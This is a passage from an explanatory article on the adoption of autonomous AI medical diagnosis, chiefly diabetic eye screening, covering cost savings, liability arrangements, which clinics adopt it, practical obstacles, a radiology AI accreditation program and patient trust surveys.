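The software also saved specialists' time. Ophthalmologists would see 55 people instead of 202, and could use the other 147 appointments for patients who need treatment. Those appointments are valuable where waiting lists are long, but the primary care clinic that frees them does not receive that benefit.

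A national screening program that already employs graders can keep more of the savings. Using software as the first grader could save England's National Health Service £8–10 million a year, or about £4 for each person screened, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*. The program screens 2.2 million people annually. Singapore uses its SELENA+ system nationally in a partly automated workflow, and screening costs there fell by 20% in a modeled estimate. Even so, few national programs have followed Scotland's lead.

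### Who pays for a mistake?

Because a primary care doctor cannot check the software's result, a clinic will want to know who is liable if the result is wrong. Digital Diagnostics accepts liability by contract for its system's diagnostic errors. The American Medical Association holds that developers of autonomous AI should bear this responsibility. Hanhart and colleagues call the company's arrangement exceptional, because most AI vendors disclaim liability and leave it with the physician. They use the term "liability sinks" for professionals who must answer for AI decisions they can hardly control.

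The manufacturer's promise is a good reason to choose an autonomous product over one whose terms make the user responsible. It also gives the company a financial incentive to prevent errors. But it probably does not cover everything that could go wrong. If the software correctly flags a patient and the clinic forgets to arrange the referral, the mistake is the clinic's. If the software clears a patient who has a melanoma at the back of the eye, it has not failed at the task it was built for, but the patient might still blame the doctor for relying on it. The contract between the company and the clinic also does not stop a patient from suing both.

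Courts have yet to settle these questions, as Nash and colleagues noted. A hospital that has a radiologist sign every report at least knows whose judgment a court would examine first. This gives the hospital a legal reason to keep a human reader, even if the reader catches few errors.

### What adopters have in common

Johns Hopkins Medicine had its own eye institute to receive patients referred by its clinics with the software. Huang and colleagues found that attendance rose at those clinics. Stanford and Nebraska Medicine also have eye specialists and information technology (IT) departments in the same organization. Stanford needed those resources. David Myung, who started its program, told KFF Health News that it took about a year to meet the health system's cybersecurity and IT requirements. Staff then had to learn to take photographs the software could use.

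This pattern fits the claims data. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, the published version of the study by Wu and colleagues, found that use of medical AI was concentrated in richer metropolitan areas with academic medical centers. That finding covers all types of medical AI and may not describe eye screening well. In the study by Shah and colleagues, almost half of the patients who had the AI eye test were Black, compared with about a quarter of those who had other imaging.

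Some adopters, such as Tarzana, are not university hospitals. Tarzana's director of clinic operations, Christian Espinoza, said that 90% of its patients are blue-collar workers who lose income when they miss work. One patient described taking a bus to a specialist, having his pupils widened and waiting a week for the result. Nearly a quarter of Tarzana's tests were positive, so the clinics were finding a lot of disease or raising many false alarms.

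### Why a clinic might hesitate or stop

Many clinics that serve such patients lack the staff to run the test. In *Using AI to Advance Equity in Eye Care* (Steinzor and Armstrong, 2026), the ophthalmologist Grayson Armstrong says that many AI tools are expensive and hard to implement, and that overwhelmed clinics often don't have time to take the photographs. If each test took ten minutes, screening 20 patients a day would take a medical assistant more than three hours.

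Poor photographs add to that work. In a Thai program, the software rejected between 8% and 39% of images, and poor lighting and unreliable internet connections disrupted screening, according to Retinal Physician. At the Mayo Clinic, when the first images failed, staff gave patients eye drops and photographed them again, according to *Diabetic Retinopathy Telemedicine Outcomes With Artificial Intelligence-Based Image Analysis*. The program also had people reread images. These precautions are sensible, but they use up some of the time an autonomous test is meant to save.

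A clinic may also lose interest if the patients it refers don't attend follow-up appointments. Even in the San Francisco Bay Area program, where follow-up nearly tripled with AI screening, 180 of 279 patients did not attend within three months, according to *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*. Someone has to keep contacting these patients, but code 92229 pays for the photographs and the analysis, not for repeated phone calls.

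Some of these obstacles are shrinking. AEYE Health has connected its software to Epic, a widely used electronic medical records system, so staff can order the test and receive the result in Epic (Retinal Physician's *DR Screening Integrated Into Epic EMR*). This removes some of the technical work that slowed Stanford down, but clinics still need an assistant to take the photographs and a specialist to treat the patients.

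### Accreditation for hospitals

Hospital radiology departments already have the imaging equipment and often use assistive AI, but American and British hospitals cannot yet let software report X-rays alone. Departments also need a way to show that they can supervise the software they have.

On December 1, 2026, the American College of Radiology launched what it calls the world's first accreditation program for radiology facilities that use AI. Ten pilot sites will begin in early 2027, according to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026). The college will examine how each facility chooses, installs and monitors its software, including whether the facility tests products locally before use, trains staff and keeps an inventory of its AI.

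The program accredits the facility rather than the software, so it will not authorize a hospital to remove the radiologist. But it could make autonomous use easier later, because a hospital that already tests software on its own images and tracks the software's performance would have much of what it needs to notice a fault when no radiologist is reading. Small hospitals may find the requirements hard to afford. The program is for radiology facilities, so it excludes primary care offices with retinal cameras, where autonomous diagnosis is most common.

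### What patients say they want

Patients are less supportive of AI when it works alone. In the radiology survey cited by Nash and colleagues, 80% of respondents supported AI but 5% supported autonomous AI. Rustam and colleagues found a milder pattern in their survey at Johns Hopkins. After trying the AI eye test, 92% of respondents were satisfied with it and 76% were comfortable with AI as part of an eye exam. But 83% would trust it more if a doctor supervised it, and 64% preferred screening led by a human even if it meant waiting longer for the result.

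These patients were already at an eye clinic, so they could easily choose a human examination. The survey did not ask people who had gone years without an exam whether they would rather have an autonomous test or none. The preference for supervision also appears outside Baltimore. Rustam and colleagues cite studies from Denmark, China and New Zealand in which 40–88% of participants would trust AI more if a doctor supervised it.

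Only 5 of 20 Black participants said they would trust the AI's result as much as a health professional's, compared with 18 of 24 Hispanic participants. The groups were small, but the result matters because Black patients are among those the technology is supposed to help most. Low trust did not prevent wider use in Johns Hopkins' primary care clinics, where attendance rose markedly among Black patients. People may accept a quick test while visiting a doctor they know, even if they would prefer a human to read it.
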